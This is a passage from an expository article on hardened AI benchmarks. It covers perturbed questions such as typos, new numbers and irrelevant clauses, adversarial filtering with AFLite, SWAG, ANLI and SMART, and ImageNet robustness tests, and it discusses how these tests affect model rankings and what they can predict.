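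How well these results apply to real use depends on the test settings. By default, every word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which is more typos than most people make, even on a phone. The models also had to answer almost immediately, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, its average loss from the worst word-level changes shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4. This small improvement suggests that the lack of reasoning time was not the main cause of the loss, at least for that model.

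Heavy typos can also make a question unanswerable. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 of the riskiest rewrites, and it found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Unanswerable questions therefore can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points.

Their best-known result is that surface changes can account for up to half of a model's performance variance. To calculate this, they marked every answer 1 for right and 0 for wrong and arranged the marks in a grid, with a row for each question and a column for each version of its wording. The total variance of the marks splits exactly into two parts:

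Var(Y) = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question.

The first term of the sum is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. An invented example with 100 questions shows how models with equal scores can differ.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
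|---|---|---|
| Questions right in every wording | 80 | 70 |
| Questions right in half the wordings | 10 | 30 |
| Questions wrong in every wording | 10 | 0 |
| Average score | 85% | 85% |
| Total variance | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Variance within questions | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Share due to wording | 20% | 59% |

In the study, the share due to wording was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Both figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so random variation in its answers counts as an effect of wording. The share describes the pattern of one model's right and wrong answers. It doesn't measure how much of the gap between two models, or how many of a model's failures in real-world use, come from wording.

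A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even one swap between neighbours, which leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of about 0.9, equivalent to a swap or two. Padding with quotation marks or new lines was more disruptive, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. An evaluator who padded the questions would therefore sometimes recommend a different model, even though padding is not an obvious reason to prefer one model over another.

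### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over it is useful for judging newer tests. Many of the 8,000 or so school mathematics problems in GSM8K had probably leaked into models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each one in 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals. A separate version added a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. The table gives a few of the results for 25 models, in per cent.

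| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason.

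Critics first attacked the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested for significance by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. But a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of over 3 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores with this error included. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. The results for all the models together gave weak evidence of a general decline.

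Two of those four significant results, for the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, look doubtful for another reason. In the original results table, each model has exactly the same score and margin of error on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the old questions differ. A copying mistake seems the most likely explanation.

The new questions may also have been harder because some used larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two small models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is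 about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop across the whole benchmark, but the other 99 templates may differ.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have since accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions and doubt that more statistical testing would add much. The disagreement is partly about how to treat the templates. The critics didn't account for the old and new questions coming from the same 100 problems, so their test could have missed real differences.

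Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, addressed this by rerunning 20 of the models and allowing difficulty to vary by template in the analysis. Eight models' performance changed significantly. They also confirmed that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers, and when they controlled for that, four of the eight effects were no longer significant. Five of the eight also disappeared when they wrote the instructions and worked examples in any of four other styles. All these models were open-weight and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

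In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected the templates, had native speakers translate them into 14 other languages, and tested open-weight models from several families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Across 705 combinations of model and language, scores were 3.1 points lower on the new questions than on the originals. The drop was 5.5 points in Russian but only 1.7 in English, where the 95% interval (−0.6 to 4.0) includes zero.

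The effect seems to be real, but it is small and doesn't help separate models. The drop had almost no correlation with a model's accuracy (−0.02), so strong and weak models lost about the same amount. With 100 templates, one model's score in one language has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than the whole English effect, so a ranking of models by how much they lost would mostly reflect noise.

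### Irrelevant details

The drops from irrelevant clauses were far too large to be sampling error, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found them statistically significant for all 25 models. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the whole test, Llama 3 8B did no better when it was first shown eight solved versions of each question without the extra clause.

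Critics of *GSM-Symbolic* raised a different objection, that some of these clauses might be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the added clauses and judged them truly irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

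Some of the rejected clauses were unfair, such as one that changed the correct total by saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points, not three. Others seem fair, such as one giving a price from last month's sale, which should not confuse anyone working out what something costs today. The choice of judge also matters, because a language model is likely to flag the clauses that mislead language models. Removing those clauses would shrink the drop even if a person would find them harmless, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering. With Claude Opus as the judge, 36% of the questions were kept, three times as many as with GPT-5.5, and the drop was still not significant. However, their judgments about which clauses were fair matched only weakly.

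The remaining test was also small. At an accuracy of 95%, a score on 117 questions has a standard error of 2 points, so the test could have missed a real drop of a few points. It seems safe to conclude that these newer models don't show the very large drops of 2024 when the added details are clearly irrelevant. Human readers would have to judge the clauses to establish how much of the original effect was a failure to reason.

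Forecasting real-world failures depends more on how often irrelevant details come up in use and what they usually mean. People rarely mention that five kiwis were small unless they think it matters. A model that tries to use every detail will lose marks on a test that adds irrelevant ones, but the same habit may help in conversations where most details matter. To find out whether it does, an evaluator would need a representative sample of real requests that contain irrelevant details.

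### Whether robustness comes with accuracy

All these tests measure a model's robustness, meaning how well it copes with changes in presentation, separately from its accuracy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this is mostly not worth doing. Different models tend to learn tasks in a similar order, and the researchers suggest that once a task is easy for a model, it is easy however it is presented. If so, a model that saturates a benchmark is also robust on that task, and a perturbed version would add little information beyond the clean score.

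They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They ran each question in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (one with no noise) and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

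Accuracy and consistency are bound to be related, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. But models with the same accuracy could in principle differ widely in consistency. A model with 97% accuracy that gives 24 answers to each of 100 questions makes 72 mistakes in 2,400 answers. If each mistake fell on a different question, the model would be consistent on only 28% of questions. On IMDB, a test of whether film reviews are positive, models with 95 to 97% accuracy were consistent on 81 to 94% of questions because their mistakes clustered on a few hard ones.

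Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare such figures with a baseline in which every answer has the same chance of being right, which would give at most 54% on IMDB. Any model that is more likely to get some questions right than others will be more consistent than this baseline, so the 92.4% is better evidence for their thesis than the gap over the baseline.

Even so, the 92.4% applies across benchmarks on which average accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. A straight line can fit such widely spread points well but help little in comparing two models near the top of one benchmark, which is when evaluators want to harden a test. In the paper's own results, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, at about 94%, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Yet the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. This 22-point difference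 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The thesis that robustness grows with accuracy also fits poorly with the results of Enevoldsen and colleagues, where the more accurate models' scores didn't fall any less when the names and numbers changed. But one study counted questions on which the answer ever changed, while the other compared average scores on old and new questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested only classification tasks and no commercial models, so the thesis may hold for choosing an option but not for calculating an answer.

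Both sides could be right. Better models do tend to be more consistent, which limits how much a perturbed score can improve a ranking of very different models. But near the ceiling, models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, so testing consistency could help distinguish them. Average scores would not reveal these differences. In this study, the choice of configuration barely changed average accuracy, even though many individual answers changed. An evaluator would have to compare the answers question by question, much as when measuring consistency over repeated tries.

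It's less clear what that information would predict, because consistency alone doesn't show which model will make more mistakes. Two models that are equally accurate over the wordings people use will fail equally often, even if one is more consistent. The consistent model fails on the same questions every time, while the inconsistent one spreads its failures over more questions. Developers can find and fix repeated failures more easily, so consistency could matter to a bank or a hospital.

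### Medical questions and real users

Medicine is a good place to look for evidence about real use because leading models nearly saturate the standard medical exams and mistakes can harm patients. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic drug names in two sets of medical exam questions, and accuracy fell by 1 to 10%. This is one of the more realistic perturbations, since patients often know a medicine only by its brand name.

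Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a harsher change by replacing the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". Clinicians checked that this was still the right choice. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for the most robust of six models and about 38 for the least robust. The test separated the models very well, but doctors asking about a patient don't offer a list of diagnoses that omits the right one. Some of the gap between models may come from how they handle an unusual option, and a model that handles it poorly could still give good advice.

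Neither study observed the models in use, so the drops can't show whether a model that is fragile on exam questions gives patients worse advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) came closer to real use in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, although they did not perturb any questions. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, any source they liked.

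When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

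The participants were acting out scenarios, not seeking help for their own symptoms, so this was still not quite real use. With only three models, the study also couldn't establish whether any test ranks models correctly. But it did find that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete information and sometimes didn't follow a correct suggestion. Perturbed exams leave out both of these causes of failure. A perturbed question still has to contain everything needed for the right answer, or the answer key would no longer apply. A model can therefore handle typos, paraphrases and brand names and still fail when a user forgets to mention a symptom.

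None of the studies of garbling, extra options, typos, paraphrases, new numbers or irrelevant clauses described here compared perturbed scores with outcomes for real users. Bean and colleagues had results from people but no perturbed scores. Researchers could combine the two with existing methods by giving a perturbed exam to more models, randomly assigning people to use them, and checking whether the perturbed scores predict the participants' mistakes better than the clean scores do.

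## Keeping only the questions that models fail

Filtering avoids the main risk of rewording because every remaining question keeps its original text and answer. But the choice of filtering model affects scores, because a system's score on the remaining questions depends partly on how closely its mistakes resemble that model's.

### How equal models can get unequal scores

Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, so they tie at 90%. To make the test harder, an evaluator runs a third model, C, and keeps only the 100 items that C misses. A misses 60 of those items and B misses 20.

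| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on all 1,000 items | 100 | 100 |
| Clean score | 90% | 90% |
| Misses on the 100 items that C fails | 60 | 20 |
| Score on the filtered test | 40% | 80% |
| Score on the 900 discarded items | 95.6% | 91.1% |

The filtered test keeps only the questions that model C fails, so a model's score is the share of C's mistakes that it avoids. A may repeat more of those mistakes than B because A and C learned from similar text. The 40-point gap between A and B is more than six times its standard error, so the filtered test clearly separates them. But A and B fail equally often on the original questions, and if those questions resemble what users ask, the two models will also fail equally often in use.

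Which of the two models scores higher on the filtered benchmark depends on which model the evaluator filters with. If the evaluator had used a model whose mistakes mostly matched B's, B could have scored 40% and A 80%. Filtering can even make a worse model score higher than a better one. If B had missed 150 of the 1,000 items but only 30 of the ones C missed, it would have trailed A by 5 points on the full benchmark but led by 30 points on the filtered one.

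### AFLite and WinoGrande

AFLite, the best-known filtering algorithm, is less crude than this. It is meant to remove questions that a model can answer from unintended clues. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) first used it on short puzzles about everyday situations. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must say who had less time to get ready for school.

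Paid workers wrote the puzzles, and people who write many puzzles tend to repeat themselves. In one puzzle that AFLite flagged, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting. A model can solve this puzzle by matching one positive word, "exciting", with another, "loved". AFLite looks for such patterns without anyone having to specify them first. With the settings for WinoGrande, it works as follows.

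1. **Represent each item.** Train the filtering model, here a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the 53,000 puzzles and then set those aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining puzzle into a list of numbers.
2. **Train weak classifiers.** Pick 10,000 puzzles at random and train a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers, to guess the right answer. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
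3. **Score each item.** Take the classifiers that did not train on a puzzle and work out what share of them guessed it correctly. If 45 out of 50 did, the puzzle's predictability score is 0.9.
4. **Remove the predictable items.** Among the puzzles that score 0.75 or more, discard the 500 with the highest scores.
5. **Repeat** with the puzzles that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500, or when no more than 10,000 remain.

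AFLite kept 12,282 puzzles. People got 94.0% of the test puzzles right, compared with 79.1% for RoBERTa and 64.9% for BERT, an older model. RoBERTa could beat BERT despite being the filtering model because AFLite discards only the puzzles that simple classifiers can guess from RoBERTa's numbers, not every puzzle RoBERTa gets right. Both models had also trained on the discarded puzzles. When they trained only on puzzles that AFLite had kept, they did no better than chance.

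WinoGrande did not stay hard for long. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that is right, the puzzles still contained clues that filtering with RoBERTa had missed. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, a later and more capable model, after it saw only a few examples. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the top WinoGrande scores partly reflect training on this kind of puzzle.

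### The same test with three different filters

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. They filtered the data three times, using ESIM (an older design), BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

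| | Original | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The three models ranked in the same order whichever one did the filtering, but the gaps between them changed a lot. BERT was 1.3 points behind RoBERTa on the original data, 4.2 points behind when ESIM did the filtering, and 9.6 points behind when BERT did. A buyer who saw only the last result would think much less of BERT. The models also trained on filtered data, so their scores reflect harder training material as well as a harder test. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when it trained on a random selection of about the same size.

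People's accuracy also fell, by up to 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard questions that are easy for good reasons as well as those that contain accidental clues.

They also have evidence that filtering removes real shortcuts. RoBERTa models trained on filtered SNLI data did better on HANS, a test that catches models that judge by overlapping words instead of meaning. On one type of HANS sentence, accuracy was 46%, compared with 28% after training on all the data and 20% on a random selection of the same size. This supports filtering as a way to choose training data, but a test made of the same questions could still rank models unfairly.

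### Replacing the wrong answers

Adversarial filtering began with a method that keeps the question and replaces its wrong answers. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) gave models a video caption, such as one describing a woman sitting down at a piano, and asked which of four endings came next. The right ending was the video's actual next caption. A language model wrote about a thousand wrong endings for each question, and four simple classifiers together judged which endings were real, using features such as length and word choice. In each round, the algorithm removed wrong endings that the classifiers had identified and substituted ones that they mistook for real. People then checked the questions.

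People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models scored below 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. BERT still scored 74.8% when they showed it only the four endings, without the description. When they also scrambled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text, using clues that the simpler classifiers had missed.

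For HellaSwag, the researchers generated the wrong endings with a better language model and used the large version of BERT as the filter. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. BERT still had the highest score of any model, ahead of the first GPT model at 41.7%, even though the example of A, B and C suggests it should have ranked unusually low on a test built from its own mistakes. A model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

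HellaSwag is therefore a counterexample to the idea that the model used for filtering always drops in the rankings. Filtering may still have lowered BERT's score by several points, but BERT may have been so much better than most of its rivals that it stayed in first place anyway.

### Writing questions against a live model

People can also write new questions while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build ANLI, which uses the same task as SNLI. A writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradicts", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted RoBERTa models.

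The table compares BERT and RoBERTa after the same ordinary training. MNLI is a standard test of the same task. Guessing would score about 33% on any of these tests.

| | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scored zero on the first test because that test contains only questions BERT got wrong. RoBERTa did better than BERT on MNLI but worse on the questions written to fool RoBERTa models. Its 3.5-point deficit in round 2 could be chance, but its 6.7-point deficit in round 3 is nearly four times the standard error. Both models did worse than guessing in those rounds, so BERT's lead is little reason to choose it.

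Some of a model's mistakes depend on luck in its training. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark AdversarialQA by having people write reading questions against each of three models. Each model scored zero on its own set by design. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies answered between 11% and 20% of the questions exactly right, although they were no better overall than the originals.

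If a developer collects the questions that version 1 of a system failed and runs version 2 on them, the score will probably rise even if version 2 is no better overall. To tell whether version 2 is better, the developer would also need to count the questions that version 1 got right and version 2 gets wrong.

### Eighteen models, each used as the filter

These comparisons involve only a few models each. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 language models on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The experiment used each model in turn to filter the datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered version.

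The researchers changed AFLite so that its weak classifiers learned only from separate training items and then scored the test items. The models under evaluation trained on ordinary, unfiltered data, so any drop in their scores came from the test alone. The researchers repeated the training and the filtering three times and averaged the results.

Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests on all four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but no model scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa.

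The rankings also changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. On the two commonsense tests, where most scores stayed far above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order varied.

Phang and colleagues then looked at how each model ranked when it and the filter had started as the same pretrained model and then been trained separately. None rose, and nearly all fell, mostly by several places, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

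Stronger filters also kept items on which human labellers had agreed less, on average. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item needed at least three matching labels to enter the dataset. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the items kept by the filters were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If three people chose one label and two chose another, a model that gives the second label is marked wrong, though its answer may be reasonable.

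The researchers offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. Stronger filters bring all the models closer to guessing on the remaining items, and guessing puts them in a random order. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so adjacent models in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so adjacent models would often swap places by chance.

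Noise can explain much of the reshuffling, but not the penalty for models that share a pretrained model with the filter. If the swaps were random, some of those models would have moved up, but none did. Collecting more questions with the same filter would reduce the noise but not this bias.

All 18 models date from 2021 or earlier and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most classify text rather than write it. The penalty could be larger or smaller for current chatbots. Phang and colleagues also ran their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA and again saw signs of a penalty for the targeted model, but they considered two benchmarks too few for a firm conclusion.

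### Removing only what every model gets right

A different selection rule barely changed how models ranked. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that removed 68.9% of ARC, a set of school science questions. The best model's score fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. Across 29 models, the rankings before and after had a Kendall's τ of 0.951, so they disagreed on about one pair of models in 40.

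SMART filters questions with seven models from seven organisations. It treats a question as easy only if all seven answer it correctly, each with confidence above 0.8. Most of the questions it removed from ARC were easy in this sense. It also removes half of each group of near-duplicates, and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone, since the models may have seen those questions in training.

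AFLite keeps the items on which one model is weak, whereas SMART keeps every item that at least one of seven models gets wrong or is unsure about, so its selection doesn't depend on a single model's mistakes. If an evaluator discarded 700 items that A, B and C had all answered correctly, A and B would each have 100 misses among the remaining 300 and would still tie, at 67%.

This rule also adds very little information about which model is better. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 items, and the evaluator removes 700 that both got right. Their scores become 83.3% and 76.7%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 6.7. But the standard error grows almost in proportion, so the gap only goes from 1.9 standard errors to 2.0, because all the items on which the models differ were already in the original test. SMART makes a benchmark cheaper to run and differences easier to see, but it does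 little to separate models that the full benchmark couldn't.

Either kind of filtering can also raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. The SMART researchers tried to remove wrongly labelled questions but were not satisfied with the results. Seven good models will rarely all agree with a wrong answer, so most wrongly labelled questions survive the filter. If 2% of ARC's 3,530 questions had wrong answers and all of them survived, they would make up 6.4% of the 1,097 questions that remain.

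### Ways to limit the bias

Several benchmarks that keep only the questions models fail use more than one model as a filter, but it matters how different those models are. In ANLI's second and third rounds, each attempt was tested against a model picked at random from a set of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds. This stops writers from exploiting the quirks of a single training run, and Bartolo and colleagues showed that those quirks are considerable. It can't remove weaknesses that all RoBERTa models share, and RoBERTa still scored lower than BERT. MedPRMBench has the same limitation because its repeated attempts all come from GPT-4o-mini, although repeating them does rule out unlucky answers.

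A panel of unrelated models is a better safeguard. Phang and colleagues suggest running AFLite with a varied set of filtering models, though they didn't test this and note that it would take much more computation. Even with a panel, filtering can affect its members' scores differently from those of other models. The models that screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, initially scored close to zero. A model outside the panel could score higher only because the questions it could answer hadn't been removed. The safest comparison therefore leaves out the filtering models and those closely related to them.

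People can check for unfair questions, and this works best after the filtering. In ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of attempts, but other people confirmed that the model was wrong in only about half of these. For AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues discarded the 12 to 17% of test questions for which none of three other people could give the writer's answer. The share was highest for questions written against the strongest model. On the video captions in HellaSwag, people at first got only 60% right, and this rose to 94% after several rounds of replacing "wrong" endings that were plausible.

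Three workers reviewed each WinoGrande puzzle before the filtering, and 68% passed. People scored 94% on the filtered puzzles, which suggests that this review was enough. In general, though, flawed items that pass an early check can make up a larger share of the benchmark once a filter removes the easy items.

Human checks don't remove the penalty for models related to the filter. In the opening example, all 100 of C's mistakes could be on fair questions, and A would still score 40%. Checking for this bias requires filtering the same benchmark again with an unrelated model. If the candidates keep their order, their ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of filter. The same check would be useful for image tests such as ImageNet-A and for safety prompts that developers collect because a model failed on them.

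### What a filtered score can forecast

A filtered test can reveal kinds of failure, but it doesn't reliably show how common each kind is. Questions involving numbers, mostly dates and ages, made up 38% of the items Nie and colleagues analysed from ANLI's first round. That figure reflects which tricks the writers thought of as well as what was difficult for BERT, and it doesn't measure how often users ask about dates.

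A filtered score can't be used as a real-world failure rate either, and the reweighting method of Mehrbakhsh and colleagues usually can't correct it. SMART is a partial exception because it keeps a random 10% of the easy questions. An evaluator can count each of those questions ten times to roughly undo that part of the filtering and estimate the score on the original benchmark.

Using a filtered test to rank systems is riskiest when the candidates are close in ability and one of them is related to the model used as the filter, because the filter penalizes that candidate. Whether the penalty is unfair depends on what users ask. A shares many of C's weaknesses, so if real requests touch on those weaknesses more often than the original 1,000 items did, A would fail more often than B in real use, and the penalty would be a useful warning.

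Of these studies, the SMART paper comes closest to providing outcome data. It compares benchmark scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Across 29 models, the correlation between ARC scores and Arena ratings rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering. On MMLU it rose by only 0.012, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it fell by 0.006. With 29 models, a correlation of 0.783 has a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.89, so even the ARC gain could be chance, although a direct comparison on the same models would be more precise. Arena ratings also measure which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a wrong answer if it is more fluent.

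To find out whether the penalty reflects a real weakness or is an artefact of the filtering, researchers would need to count the errors that a dozen or more models make on the same random sample of real requests. Some of the models would have to be related to the filter model and others unrelated, with similar clean scores in both groups. If the related models made more errors, the filtered test would have predicted a difference that the clean test did not. The studies of AFLite, HellaSwag, ANLI and AdversarialQA compared models on other tests and did not collect such counts.

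## Image classifiers: corrupted, filtered and newly collected test images

Researchers have compared harder tests with independent results more often for image classifiers than for text models, because they can collect new photos and run hundreds of models on them. Most of this work uses ImageNet, whose standard test set has 50,000 photos in 1,000 classes, such as Persian cat or garbage truck. Researchers can use new photos to check whether a harder test predicts results on images that nobody edited or chose for their difficulty, although those results aren't a record of failures in real use.

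### Three kinds of harder ImageNet test

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by damaging the test photos with software. They used 15 corruptions, including random noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, so every photo has 75 damaged versions.

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

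CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. Suppose a classifier's five error rates in fog add up to 240 points and AlexNet's add up to 360. The classifier's corruption error for fog is then 67%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%. Its advantage over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted photos than on clean ones, where it made 55% as many errors (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term. By that measure, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, so the newer networks did better on corrupted photos mainly because they did better on all photos.

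ImageNet-A uses adversarial filtering instead. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded unaltered photos from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photo if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how many photos could show the same mistake, such as a lynx classified as a Persian cat, and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filtering and 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes. The final test included 80 of them.

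The finished set has 7,500 photos in 200 classes. The team estimated that people get about 90% right. DenseNet-121, a network the team didn't use for filtering, got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard photos of the same classes. The photos therefore expose weaknesses that many networks of the time shared but, like other filtered tests, they don't show how often those weaknesses cause errors on unfiltered photos.

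Other researchers collected new photos without using a model to choose them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, while the order of the models barely changed. The way the images were selected may explain part of the drop. A later analysis cited by Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would leave a drop of about 3.6 points.

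ObjectNet changes the test images more. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers had crowd workers photograph objects while controlling the background, rotation and viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. ObjectNet's classes overlap with 113 of ImageNet's.

### Effective robustness

A model can score well on any of these tests just because it is a good classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that its clean score would lead one to expect:

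ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

Taori and colleagues derived the function β from ordinary models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. They converted each model's clean and shifted accuracies to log odds, because accuracies near 100% have little room to rise, then plotted shifted against clean and fitted a line.

Suppose the line shows that an ordinary model's odds of being right halve on a new set of photos. The results below for two models use accuracies from an illustration by Taori and colleagues and an invented line.

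| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Odds of being right on clean photos | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Expected odds on new photos | 2 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Expected accuracy on new photos | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Actual accuracy on new photos | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points |

Model A is much more robust, but a buyer should prefer B because it makes fewer mistakes on both sets. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy. It also helps judge a hardened test, because it isolates the part of a result that the clean score doesn't predict.

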